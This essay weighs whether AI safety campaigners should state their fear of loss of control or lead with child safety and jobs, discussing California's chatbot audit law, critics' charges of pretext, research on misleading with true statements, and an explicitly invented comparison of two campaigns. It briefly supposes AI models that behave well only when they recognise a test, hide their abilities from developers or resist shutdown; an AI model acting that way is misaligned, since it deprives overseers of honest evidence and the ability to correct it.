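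Before a company offers a new or substantially changed companion chatbot to children in California, it will have to assess the risks to them and document how it reduces those risks. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026), an independent auditor will also have to examine the company by the start of 2029 or before it first offers a chatbot, whichever is later. Further audits follow every two years, and before any substantial change that makes the chatbot riskier for children. The company sends a summary to the Attorney General and publishes a shorter one, though companies with revenue under $500 million don't have to do either until 2032. California is the first state to require independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq.

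| Measure that could spill over | SB 53 (2025) | SB 243 (2025) | Adam's Law (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment before release | Large developers publish summaries of their own assessments | None | Companies assess risks to children |
| Independent audit | None, but companies disclose their use of outside assessors | None, after amendment | Every two years, on child safety |
| Liability | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Injured users can sue | Penalties for each affected child, and some families can sue |
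| Openness | Safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Suicide protocols and annual counts | Child safety policies, audit summaries and public complaints |

The legislators who acted to protect children required independent audits, which SB 53 does not require. Trippenbach and colleagues had predicted that anger over suicides linked to chatbots could produce such rules, and it did so within a year.

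The audits may not help much against loss of control, though. A draft of the bill in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* defines them as checks on whether a company has the controls and processes it needs to comply with the child safety rules. An auditor in 2029 might check that a company's chatbot stops after the one-hour limit on continuous use, refuses to flirt with a 14-year-old and gives the right answer to a child in danger. She could complete the audit without checking whether the company's models would resist shutdown.

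A child safety auditor might still find something important about loss of control by accident. If the chatbot behaves well only when it seems to recognise a test, her results are weak evidence of how it treats real children, so she has to investigate. Someone worried about loss of control would also want auditors to catch a model that misleads its testers, so in a case like this the two aims require the same work. But when the company trains a far more powerful model for its own researchers, she has no child safety reason to examine it, because no child can use it.

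A company can also avoid most of the requirements by barring children and publishing how it checks ages. The first audits may not happen until 2029, which is late if, as Soares and Yudkowsky fear, AI could outdo human researchers within a few years. Legislators had planned to move faster, with an earlier version of the bill requiring annual audits, according to a California Legislature analysis.

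The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly supported the bill. This could mean that the rules will not burden the company much, or that a large developer can tolerate independent audits. If the company can tolerate them, it will find it harder to argue that audits of its most powerful models would be unworkable. An advocate can now ask legislators to combine two things they have already accepted separately, the audits in Adam's Law and the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53. Legislators would have to pass another law to do this, and she would have to tell them about loss of control to explain why it is needed.

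Adam's Law also fits Leicht's view fairly well. It came from a narrow campaign about children, not from a broad movement that hoped to address extinction risk eventually. According to the same legislative analysis, Encode AI, the group he praises, supported the bill, while the Children's Advocacy Institute opposed that version. He and Trippenbach's group agree that narrow campaigns can win. They would disagree about whether to expect those campaigns to address catastrophe as well, which Adam's Law does not yet do.

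### What a recruit ends up working on

A legislator's vote counts the same whatever his reason for casting it, but an employee's reason matters more because it influences hundreds of small decisions that nobody else will check.

An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum shows how recruitment can go wrong. It began with *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance of shaping AI development*, a post for longtermists, who think that improving the distant future is among the most important things people can do. Some arguments for working on AI are detailed accounts of how it could cause a catastrophe. Others rest only on the claims that transformative AI may arrive this century and that influencing it would then be one of the best ways to improve the long-term future.

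The post's author thought the general argument was stronger because it does not depend on any particular scenario. People sometimes found fault with one scenario and wrongly concluded that they had refuted the whole case for working on AI. But introductory courses usually presented a more specific argument, about AI systems with the wrong goals, and the author wanted this to change.

A commenter agreed that the general argument was more likely to be right but thought it gave people little idea of what to do. Someone who knows only that humans have damaged the climate can't choose a remedy as well as someone who knows that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth. The author suggested that a course first give people the strongest reason to care and then help them work out how to act.

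The commenter replied with an imaginary conversation. Alice, a safety researcher, tells Bob that AI as capable as people will have an enormous effect on the world. Bob agrees, and says it had better not discriminate against people of colour or make wars more devastating. Alice says she is glad he agrees, and when he asks how he can help, she gets him to work on training AI systems with human feedback so that they pursue the goals their developers intended. The commenter thought Alice had "tricked Bob" into this work, because what had convinced him should have led him to campaign against military uses of AI.

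Alice had answered "why should I care about this?" for one problem and "what should I do?" for another. The author conceded that a person won over by a particular argument should try to fix the problem it describes, but still defended using a very general argument that doesn't point to any one job, as long as recruits then think hard about what could go wrong before they choose their work. The commenter accepted this. Another reader warned that thinking through what could go wrong might not be easy, because few people had worked out detailed scenarios, and those people disagreed with each other.

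Suppose the woman's group hires a programmer who applied because of Adam Raine's death, and asks her to design tests for models that hide their abilities from their developers. Nobody has given her a reason to think these tests are urgent. When she has a free afternoon, she will improve the tests for conversations with teenagers instead, and if a model passes those, she will think the important work is finished. Her manager would have to keep correcting her, and she might reasonably ask why the interview had been all about children.

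The group could avoid this by explaining its fear about loss of control before it offers her the job. If the explanation convinces her, she has her own reason to design good tests for deception. If it doesn't, she would do better at a children's charity, and the group should hire someone else.

PauseAI US can be less strict about volunteers' reasons. Everyone on a march makes the same demand, whatever brought them there, so they only need to agree on the solution. A volunteer who later joins the staff and helps decide what the group demands next will need to know which danger the demand is meant to prevent.

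## What it costs when an unstated reason comes to light

A campaign's employees eventually find out what its leaders fear, and outsiders can learn it from a journalist, an opponent or the campaign's own publications. Suppose the state senator has spent two months telling his district about the call centre when a newspaper reports that the woman who briefed him works for a group that exists to prevent human extinction. He may not mind, since the 300 people still lost their jobs. But he may feel that she used him, drop his bill and warn his colleagues not to meet her.

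Several critics say they have already caught AI safety campaigners doing what she did.

### Choosing whatever sways the public

Andrew Ng, who teaches AI and invests in companies that build it, makes the charge in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a 2026 letter to AI developers. He says the argument that AI could cause human extinction has largely failed, and developers should expect a flood of messages about other harms, such as AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage. As evidence, he cites a large message test by a British group. He doesn't name the group, but his description resembles Social Change Lab's research.

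He calls AI-enabled warfare alarming and any job loss tragic, but he objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI, because he thinks this leaves the public with a distorted picture. He argues that people already believe data centres do far more environmental damage than they do, and that companies that hired too many people during the pandemic now blame AI for layoffs it did not cause.

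Ng also considers whether a group's position is consistent, or whether it promotes whatever concern seems likely to sway the public at the time. This is the most useful part of his letter, because anyone can check it without knowing what campaigners privately believe. A group that demanded the same halt over extinction in 2023, water use in 2025 and chatbots in 2026 would need to explain the changes. It might have a good explanation, since the evidence about chatbots and children did become more worrying in those years. But the group would have to show how the evidence led it to change its argument, and why the new argument supports the same demand.

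After discussing the campaigners' methods, Ng supports a White House proposal for federal rules that would override state laws limiting AI development. If legislators come to see state AI laws as the product of propaganda, they may vote to override good ones along with bad ones.

Ng learned of the British study from AI Panic, a newsletter by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. According to the newsletter's listing in the directory Reletter, she presented the study as evidence that "AI doomers" were changing their message after years of warnings about extinction had failed. According to a summary in the technology newsletter Ben's Bites, she had earlier accused the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory of testing messages to spread fear. The groups had found, for instance, that "dangerous AI" worked better on Republicans and "superintelligent AI" on Democrats.

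According to that summary, though, both groups were looking for the best way to convince people that AI could cause human extinction. That was the reason they held, and they were choosing how to word it, which Soares could accept. Testing messages doesn't necessarily mean a campaigner is hiding anything.

### Is Humans First a front?

The accusation against Humans First is more specific. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article for conservative readers, calls the group a fake grassroots movement that effective altruists built to "infiltrate the right". (*Astroturf* is a campaign that looks like a spontaneous movement of citizens but is the work of a hidden sponsor.)

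Part of this is right. The Dossier reports that two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated Humans First without advertising where they worked, and that the centre had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The details about the incorporation rest on The Dossier's reporting alone, but NBC News also reported the centre's early support for the group. The centre exists largely because of the risk of extinction, so Humans First did begin with people who feared it.

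The Dossier also says that the group first presented Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Stephen Bannon's programme, as a co-founder and later as a senior fellow. AIChief, retelling a report in The Verge, calls him a co-founder, so his title may well have changed. But organisations change people's titles for many reasons, so the change is weak evidence that anyone was hiding something.

There is much less evidence for the claim that Humans First is a "censorship vehicle." The Dossier quotes no proposal from the group that would restrict political speech. It argues mainly that effective altruists use the word "safety" so loosely that it can mean either protecting children or suppressing inconvenient views.

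The Future of Life Institute was also open about its part in the wider coalition. The Dossier describes the declaration signed by Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and labour unions as the product of carefully engineered meetings, including one of about 90 political and civic leaders at a New Orleans hotel. But Hardin announced the declaration on the institute's own website, with a contact address at the institute and a statement from its president. Randi Weingarten, who leads a teachers' union, helped draft the declaration. AIChief quotes her as saying that the union and the institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it".

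The Dossier concedes that Beck and Bannon may have reached their views independently, but complains that the coalition's architects "harvested" those views. This concession considerably weakens the charge of astroturfing, because a sponsor who pays for a hall full of people who already distrust AI companies is organising existing public support, not inventing it by paying actors to hold placards.

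People in that hall could still reasonably want to know who paid for it. The Dossier says the group doesn't name its founders on its website. If so, someone who came because of a data centre would have had to find the NBC report to learn about the Center for AI Safety, and the group could have avoided a good deal of trouble by adding a sentence about this to its website.

Two comments beneath the article suggest that exposing an unstated reason might harm other people too. One reader thought it shameful that Beck had fallen for a trap, although the article had just said that his concerns might be genuine. Another wrote that people in "the firearms world" had learned to distrust the word "safety". Both readers were probably hostile from the start, so their comments are weak evidence about the general public. But their criticism fell on Beck, who had his own reasons for signing, and on the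 word "safety", which is also used by people who only want to protect children from chatbots.

### When the stated reason is weak

A campaigner's argument can also fail when somebody checks its evidence. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn examined every citation about biological risk in a policy paper that called for a ban on powerful open models.

1a3orn judged that none of the citations gave good evidence for the paper's conclusion. The best were statements by Anthropic, based on data that nobody outside the company could see. The rest ultimately depended on a single experiment, which had no control group of people with only a search engine. 1a3orn concluded that the citations gave "an illusion of evidence", because a reader would see many of them and assume they were based on many experiments.

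The researchers accepted that, without such a comparison, their experiment did not show that existing open models made bioterrorism significantly easier for non-experts. They said they were mainly worried about future models. That worry is reasonable, but people who ask for a ban because of future dangers should say that this is their reason.

Weak citations don't prove a hidden motive, since the paper's authors could have been careless, or sincerely convinced by evidence that did not convince 1a3orn. But a campaigner who mainly fears loss of control has less reason to check the evidence on bioweapons, because she would want restrictions on powerful models even if it were all worthless. If a critic then finds the flaws, her audience has reason to doubt her both for using bad evidence and for not stating her main concern.

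The evidence may also get stronger after the critic has examined it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) describes how general chatbots and specialised biological design tools are starting to merge. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects people to ask AI agents biology questions, and the agents to run the specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. So even if 1a3orn was right about the citations in 2023, that doesn't settle how dangerous such systems are now.

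### What the campaigners can say back

The simplest reply to Ng and Weiss-Blatt is that the campaigners published the research themselves, which they would be unlikely to do if they had a secret plan. The Centre for Future Generations, which co-wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* with the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State, offers the full paper for download. Social Change Lab's proposal on Manifund was also public and described the "mobilization gap" the lab hoped to close.

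That is a fair defence of the researchers, who disclosed publicly what they were doing. It works less well for a campaigner who uses their results, because the people who read such disclosures are mostly colleagues, journalists and opponents. A parent who sees a video about chatbots will not read a paper on message testing first, and may hear about it later from a critic, who will describe it less kindly than the researchers did. When Transformer suggests that everyday worries "may be the gateway that gets x-risk on the table", it reports the strategy openly, but a critic can quote the line to people who were drawn in by those worries without knowing about the strategy.

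Being open about the practice can also backfire. Hillary Clinton was heavily criticized in 2016 over a leaked speech in which she said that politicians need both a public and a private position. Many politicians would privately agree with her, but few would say so unprompted.

Campaigners can also reply that their opponents choose arguments. Some of the evidence comes from Ng, who says that big AI companies have called AI dangerous to block competing open models, and that oil companies spent years frightening people about nuclear power. He also blames politicians who want to alarm voters and individuals who want attention. Much of what he calls propaganda therefore has nothing to do with a concealed fear of extinction.

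This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only the safety movement argues selectively, but it doesn't excuse the practice. It may not help much with lawmakers, since they already know what an oil company's lobbyist wants. They listen to a campaigner with no product to sell partly because they believe she is telling them what worries her, so she has more to lose than the lobbyist if an unstated reason comes to light.

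Campaigners would still have been accused of pretext if they had stated their fear of extinction first. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* presents extinction as the convenient story. AlgorithmWatch suspects that the heads of AI companies saw how powerful the story was and promoted it, and that politicians and journalists found it easier to relate to than statistical bias. A campaigner who leads with jobs may be accused of hiding a fear of extinction. One who leads with extinction may be accused of helping companies distract people from present harms, but if she has been candid, she can at least answer by repeating what she first said.

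She may also gain the respect Ng has for people who sincerely fear extinction. But he is glad that his side beat back their argument, so his respect has not won them any policies.

### What exposure does to trust

The best experimental evidence concerns people selling land. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studied paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, as Bill Clinton did about Monica Lewinsky.

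In their face-to-face experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a property and negotiated with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development. Each buyer ran a residential firm but planned to develop the land commercially. When the students asked whether they would do so, some buyers admitted it, some lied, and others answered truthfully that they had only ever developed residential property before.

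After the negotiation, the students rated how much they trusted the buyer, from 1 to 7. Then they opened an envelope that revealed the buyer's real plan, and rated him again.

| Buyer's answer | Average price the seller would accept | Trust before the envelope | Change in trust afterwards | Honesty rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | $53.6 million | 4.67 | No significant drop | 5.99 |
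| Misled with a true statement | $46.5 million | 5.05 | −1.85 | 2.98 |
| Lied | $45.2 million | 4.82 | −2.24 | 2.32 |

Until the envelope, the misleading buyers had saved about $7 million and lost no trust. Afterwards, the students rated them about as dishonest as the liars, and the small difference was not statistically significant. The students also became much less willing to negotiate with either again. An online experiment with 155 people, who only imagined the negotiation, gave a similar result. On the same scale, trust in a misleading buyer averaged 2.54, compared with 2.18 for a liar and 3.54 for an honest buyer.

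People who mislead don't seem to expect this. When Rogers and colleagues paired people in an online chat, buyers who had been told to mislead rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, but the sellers rated it at 2.8 once they knew the truth. Like the woman in the senator's office, the buyers could tell themselves that everything they had said was true. In a survey of 184 executives, about a third thought they were being honest when they misled someone with true statements, compared with 5% when they lied.

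The chat experiment also gives a reason to doubt that misleading people pays, even before anyone finds out. Buyers with instructions to mislead made about $1.6 million more when they reached a deal, but 15% of them failed to reach one, compared with 2% of those with instructions to be honest. Counting the failed negotiations, the two groups earned almost the same. (When the researchers sorted buyers by what they actually said, the difference in failed deals was no longer significant.)

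Misleading someone seems worse when they have asked a direct question. In the last experiment, 255 people imagined that they had misled a car buyer about a faulty engine. Those whose buyer had asked about the engine rated themselves less ethical (2.74 out of 7) than those whose buyer had asked only about dents (3.41). The paper's abstract presents this as a finding about how victims judge, but the participants were judging themselves as sellers. The result still fits the difference between the woman's speech about the call centre and her smile when the senator told her why he thought she had come.

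Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, has been accused of falsifying data in other research, which she denies. On *Living #49*, the Many Co-Authors page where her collaborators report who collected the data, three of the other four authors say she had no part in collecting it for the six main experiments, and the fourth doesn't know. They say she was involved in the survey of executives. They list public data only for that survey, so outsiders can't easily recheck the rest of the paper.

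Even if the results are sound, they may overstate what a campaigner would lose. The buyer and seller had opposing interests, and the buyer concealed a fact worth millions of dollars. The senator was right about the call centre and wrong about the woman's motive, so if his reason for supporting her law still holds, he may decide that she did him no harm. Rogers and colleagues also studied single encounters. They always revealed the truth themselves, so their experiments don't show how often it would otherwise come out. They note that people who mislead others in everyday life can choose occasions when nobody is likely to find out.

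### Learning that one is useful

People can also react badly to an openly stated reason. Companies often say they want a diverse workforce because it improves their results, an argument that Oriane Georgeac and Aneeta Rattan call the business case. The alternative is the fairness case, that diversity is the right thing to do. London Business School's *The business case for diversity is backfiring* reports that more than 80% of the 500 largest American companies used the business case.

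In Georgeac and Rattan's *The business case for diversity backfires* (2023), people read either a business case or a fairness case for diversity and then said how much they expected to belong at the company. Among 151 LGBTQ+ professionals, the business case lowered that expectation and, with it, their interest in joining. Two more experiments, with 371 and 509 participants, found the same among women looking for jobs in science and engineering. In another, with 480 African American students, the business case did worse than both the fairness case and a neutral text. The Smith School of Business reports the researchers' rough estimate that the business case was two to three times as harmful to African Americans as the fairness case, which suggests that the fairness case also did some harm.

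Men looking for jobs in science and engineering showed no such effect. Georgeac and Rattan attribute the results to *social identity threat*, the fear of being judged as a member of a group. A man reading about the value of hiring women had little reason to feel this fear.

A parent who learns that a campaign wanted her because parents are persuasive might feel something similar, and so might the workers McCoy wants at the front because they will fight the hardest. But the companies had stated their instrumental reason from the start, and their readers reacted to the reason itself, so disclosure would not solve this problem. A campaigner who openly tells parents "we need you because lawmakers listen to you" may still drive them away. She would do better if she could also truthfully say that she wants to protect their children.

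The research closest to a campaigner's choice is on *moral reframing*, which means arguing for a policy by appealing to the audience's values instead of one's own. For example, an environmentalist might tell conservatives that pollution spoils the purity of their country. Studies have generally found that such messages change more minds than ordinary ones. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, asked 249 American liberals whether they would use such a message. Those who were willing thought it would work, while the others worried about their integrity.

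People on both sides of the argument about AI safety would recognise themselves in that result. But it measures how speakers feel about reframing, and the damage when an unstated reason comes to light depends on how listeners then feel about the speaker. A campaigner may feel uncomfortable with reframing that her audience wouldn't mind. She may also feel comfortable with reframing that they would mind, just as the executives thought their misleading statements were honest. To measure the damage, an experiment on persuasion would have to tell the audience what the speaker really believed, and then ask whether they still thought her sincere.

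### The reason everyone could agree on

In May 2003, a few weeks after American troops took Baghdad, US deputy secretary of defence Paul Wolfowitz explained to Vanity Fair why the government had based its case for invading Iraq on weapons of mass destruction. For bureaucratic reasons, he said, "we settled on the one issue that everyone could agree on".

Many opponents of the war took this as an admission that the weapons had been a pretext. In the Pentagon's transcript, which is less damning, Wolfowitz said there had always been three fundamental concerns: weapons of mass destruction, support for terrorism and the Iraqi government's criminal treatment of its own people. He presented the weapons as a reason he and his colleagues really held, and said they had put it first because the different parts of the government could agree on it. By this account, he did roughly what Jimenez thinks an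 advocate may do.

By late 2004, American inspectors had concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction when the war began. The government had justified the war mainly by those weapons, and it could not easily rely on its other two reasons instead. Officials had disagreed most about the links to terrorism, and Wolfowitz himself had said that helping the Iraqis would not by itself have justified risking American lives on such a scale.

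The case is an imperfect parallel for AI safety, mainly because the stated reason was false. People would have felt misled even if Wolfowitz had never given the interview, and the mounting deaths gave them stronger grounds for anger than his choice of words. Nobody can separate the effect of his remark from that of the war. The government also relied on secret intelligence, whereas the senator can telephone the call centre. Finally, an audit law can be repealed, unlike an invasion.

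Suppose a country passes a strict law on powerful models because the public has heard that they will help terrorists make bioweapons, and better experiments then show that the models help very little. Supporters who wanted the law because of loss of control would have to give their real reason just when the public had most cause to distrust them. They would be in a much stronger position if they had mentioned it from the start, even as a secondary reason. An advocate who leads with harm to children runs less of this risk, as long as she keeps to documented cases.

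### An invented comparison of two campaigns

If a campaigner's unstated reason is exposed, how much that matters depends on the other factors that determine how many supporters she ends up with. The following numbers are invented to show how they all combine.

An indirect campaign leads with jobs and wins 300 converts. Many of them would be satisfied with retraining, so only 40%, or 120, support the policy that would reduce the risk of losing control. The campaign's actual reason has a 50% chance of coming to light, and if it does, 30% of those supporters leave. On average, the campaign therefore loses 15% of them and keeps 102.

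A candid campaign leads with the risk of extinction and wins only 150 converts. Because they have heard the reason for the policy, 80% of them, or 120 people, support it. The campaign also has no unstated reason that could come to light later.

The candid campaign wins by 18 supporters. Lowering the chance of exposure can't put the indirect campaign ahead, because even if nobody ever found out, it would have 120 supporters and only tie. The share of the indirect campaign's converts who support the right policy matters more. With the risk of exposure included, the two campaigns would tie if that share rose from 40% to just over 47%, and the indirect one would win at 48%.

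| What changes | Indirect campaign | Candid campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 102 | 120 |
| No chance of exposure | 120 | 120 |
| Exposure is certain | 84 | 120 |
| 48% of indirect converts support the policy | 122 | 120 |
| 60% support it, and exposure is certain | 126 | 120 |
| The candid campaign wins only 120 converts | 102 | 96 |

A campaigner who starts with jobs should therefore worry first about whether the people she persuades will want the right law. If she can explain the link between jobs and that law well enough to persuade 60% of them to support it, she could still come out ahead even if her actual reason were certain to be exposed. But explaining the link may require her to talk about loss of control, in which case she has disclosed her actual reason and has much less to fear from exposure.

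The indirect campaign averages 102 supporters, but it has 120 if its reason stays hidden and 84 if the reason comes out. If a law needs 100 supporters, the indirect campaign has an even chance of passing it, while the candid campaign passes it every time.

The comparison favors the candid campaign by assuming that nobody will leave because a critic calls extinction a distraction from real harms. If accusations like AlgorithmWatch's drove away 15% of its supporters, it would also end up with 102. But the comparison also favors the indirect campaign, because it leaves out the harm that campaign's exposure could do to others. If the exposure made people distrust an honest children's charity, the charity would lose supporters through no fault of its own, and the campaigner would have no reason to include them in her calculation.

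### What nobody has measured

There is some evidence for parts of this calculation, such as the message tests in which people found jobs more compelling than extinction. But there appear to be no published estimates of how often the public learns of an AI safety campaign's unstated reason, or of how many supporters leave when it does, so the 30% in the example could be 3% or 80%.

The chance of exposure differs between audiences. The movement as a whole is almost certain to be exposed, since its strategists have published their reasoning and The Philadelphia Inquirer has described its turn from lobbying elite institutions to making social media videos as a change of strategy. A viewer of one of those videos may never hear about this, but a lawmaker probably will, because the AI industry has a strong incentive to tell him.

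An experiment could fill much of the gap. Researchers could give 2,000 people an accurate leaflet about chatbots and children, in which a group calls for independent audits of AI companies. In 500 of the leaflets, the group would add that it worries most about AI escaping human control. Another 500 people would read the ordinary leaflet and then a hostile article revealing that worry. A further 500 would read the ordinary leaflet and then an equally hostile article accusing the group of wasting money, so that researchers could separate the effect of the hidden reason from that of any bad press. The last 500 would read only the ordinary leaflet.

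A week later, the researchers would ask everyone whether they trusted the group, whether they trusted an unrelated children's charity, and whether they still wanted the audits. The last two answers matter more than the first. If people stopped trusting the group but still wanted the audits, the campaigner would have lost her reputation but not public support for her law.
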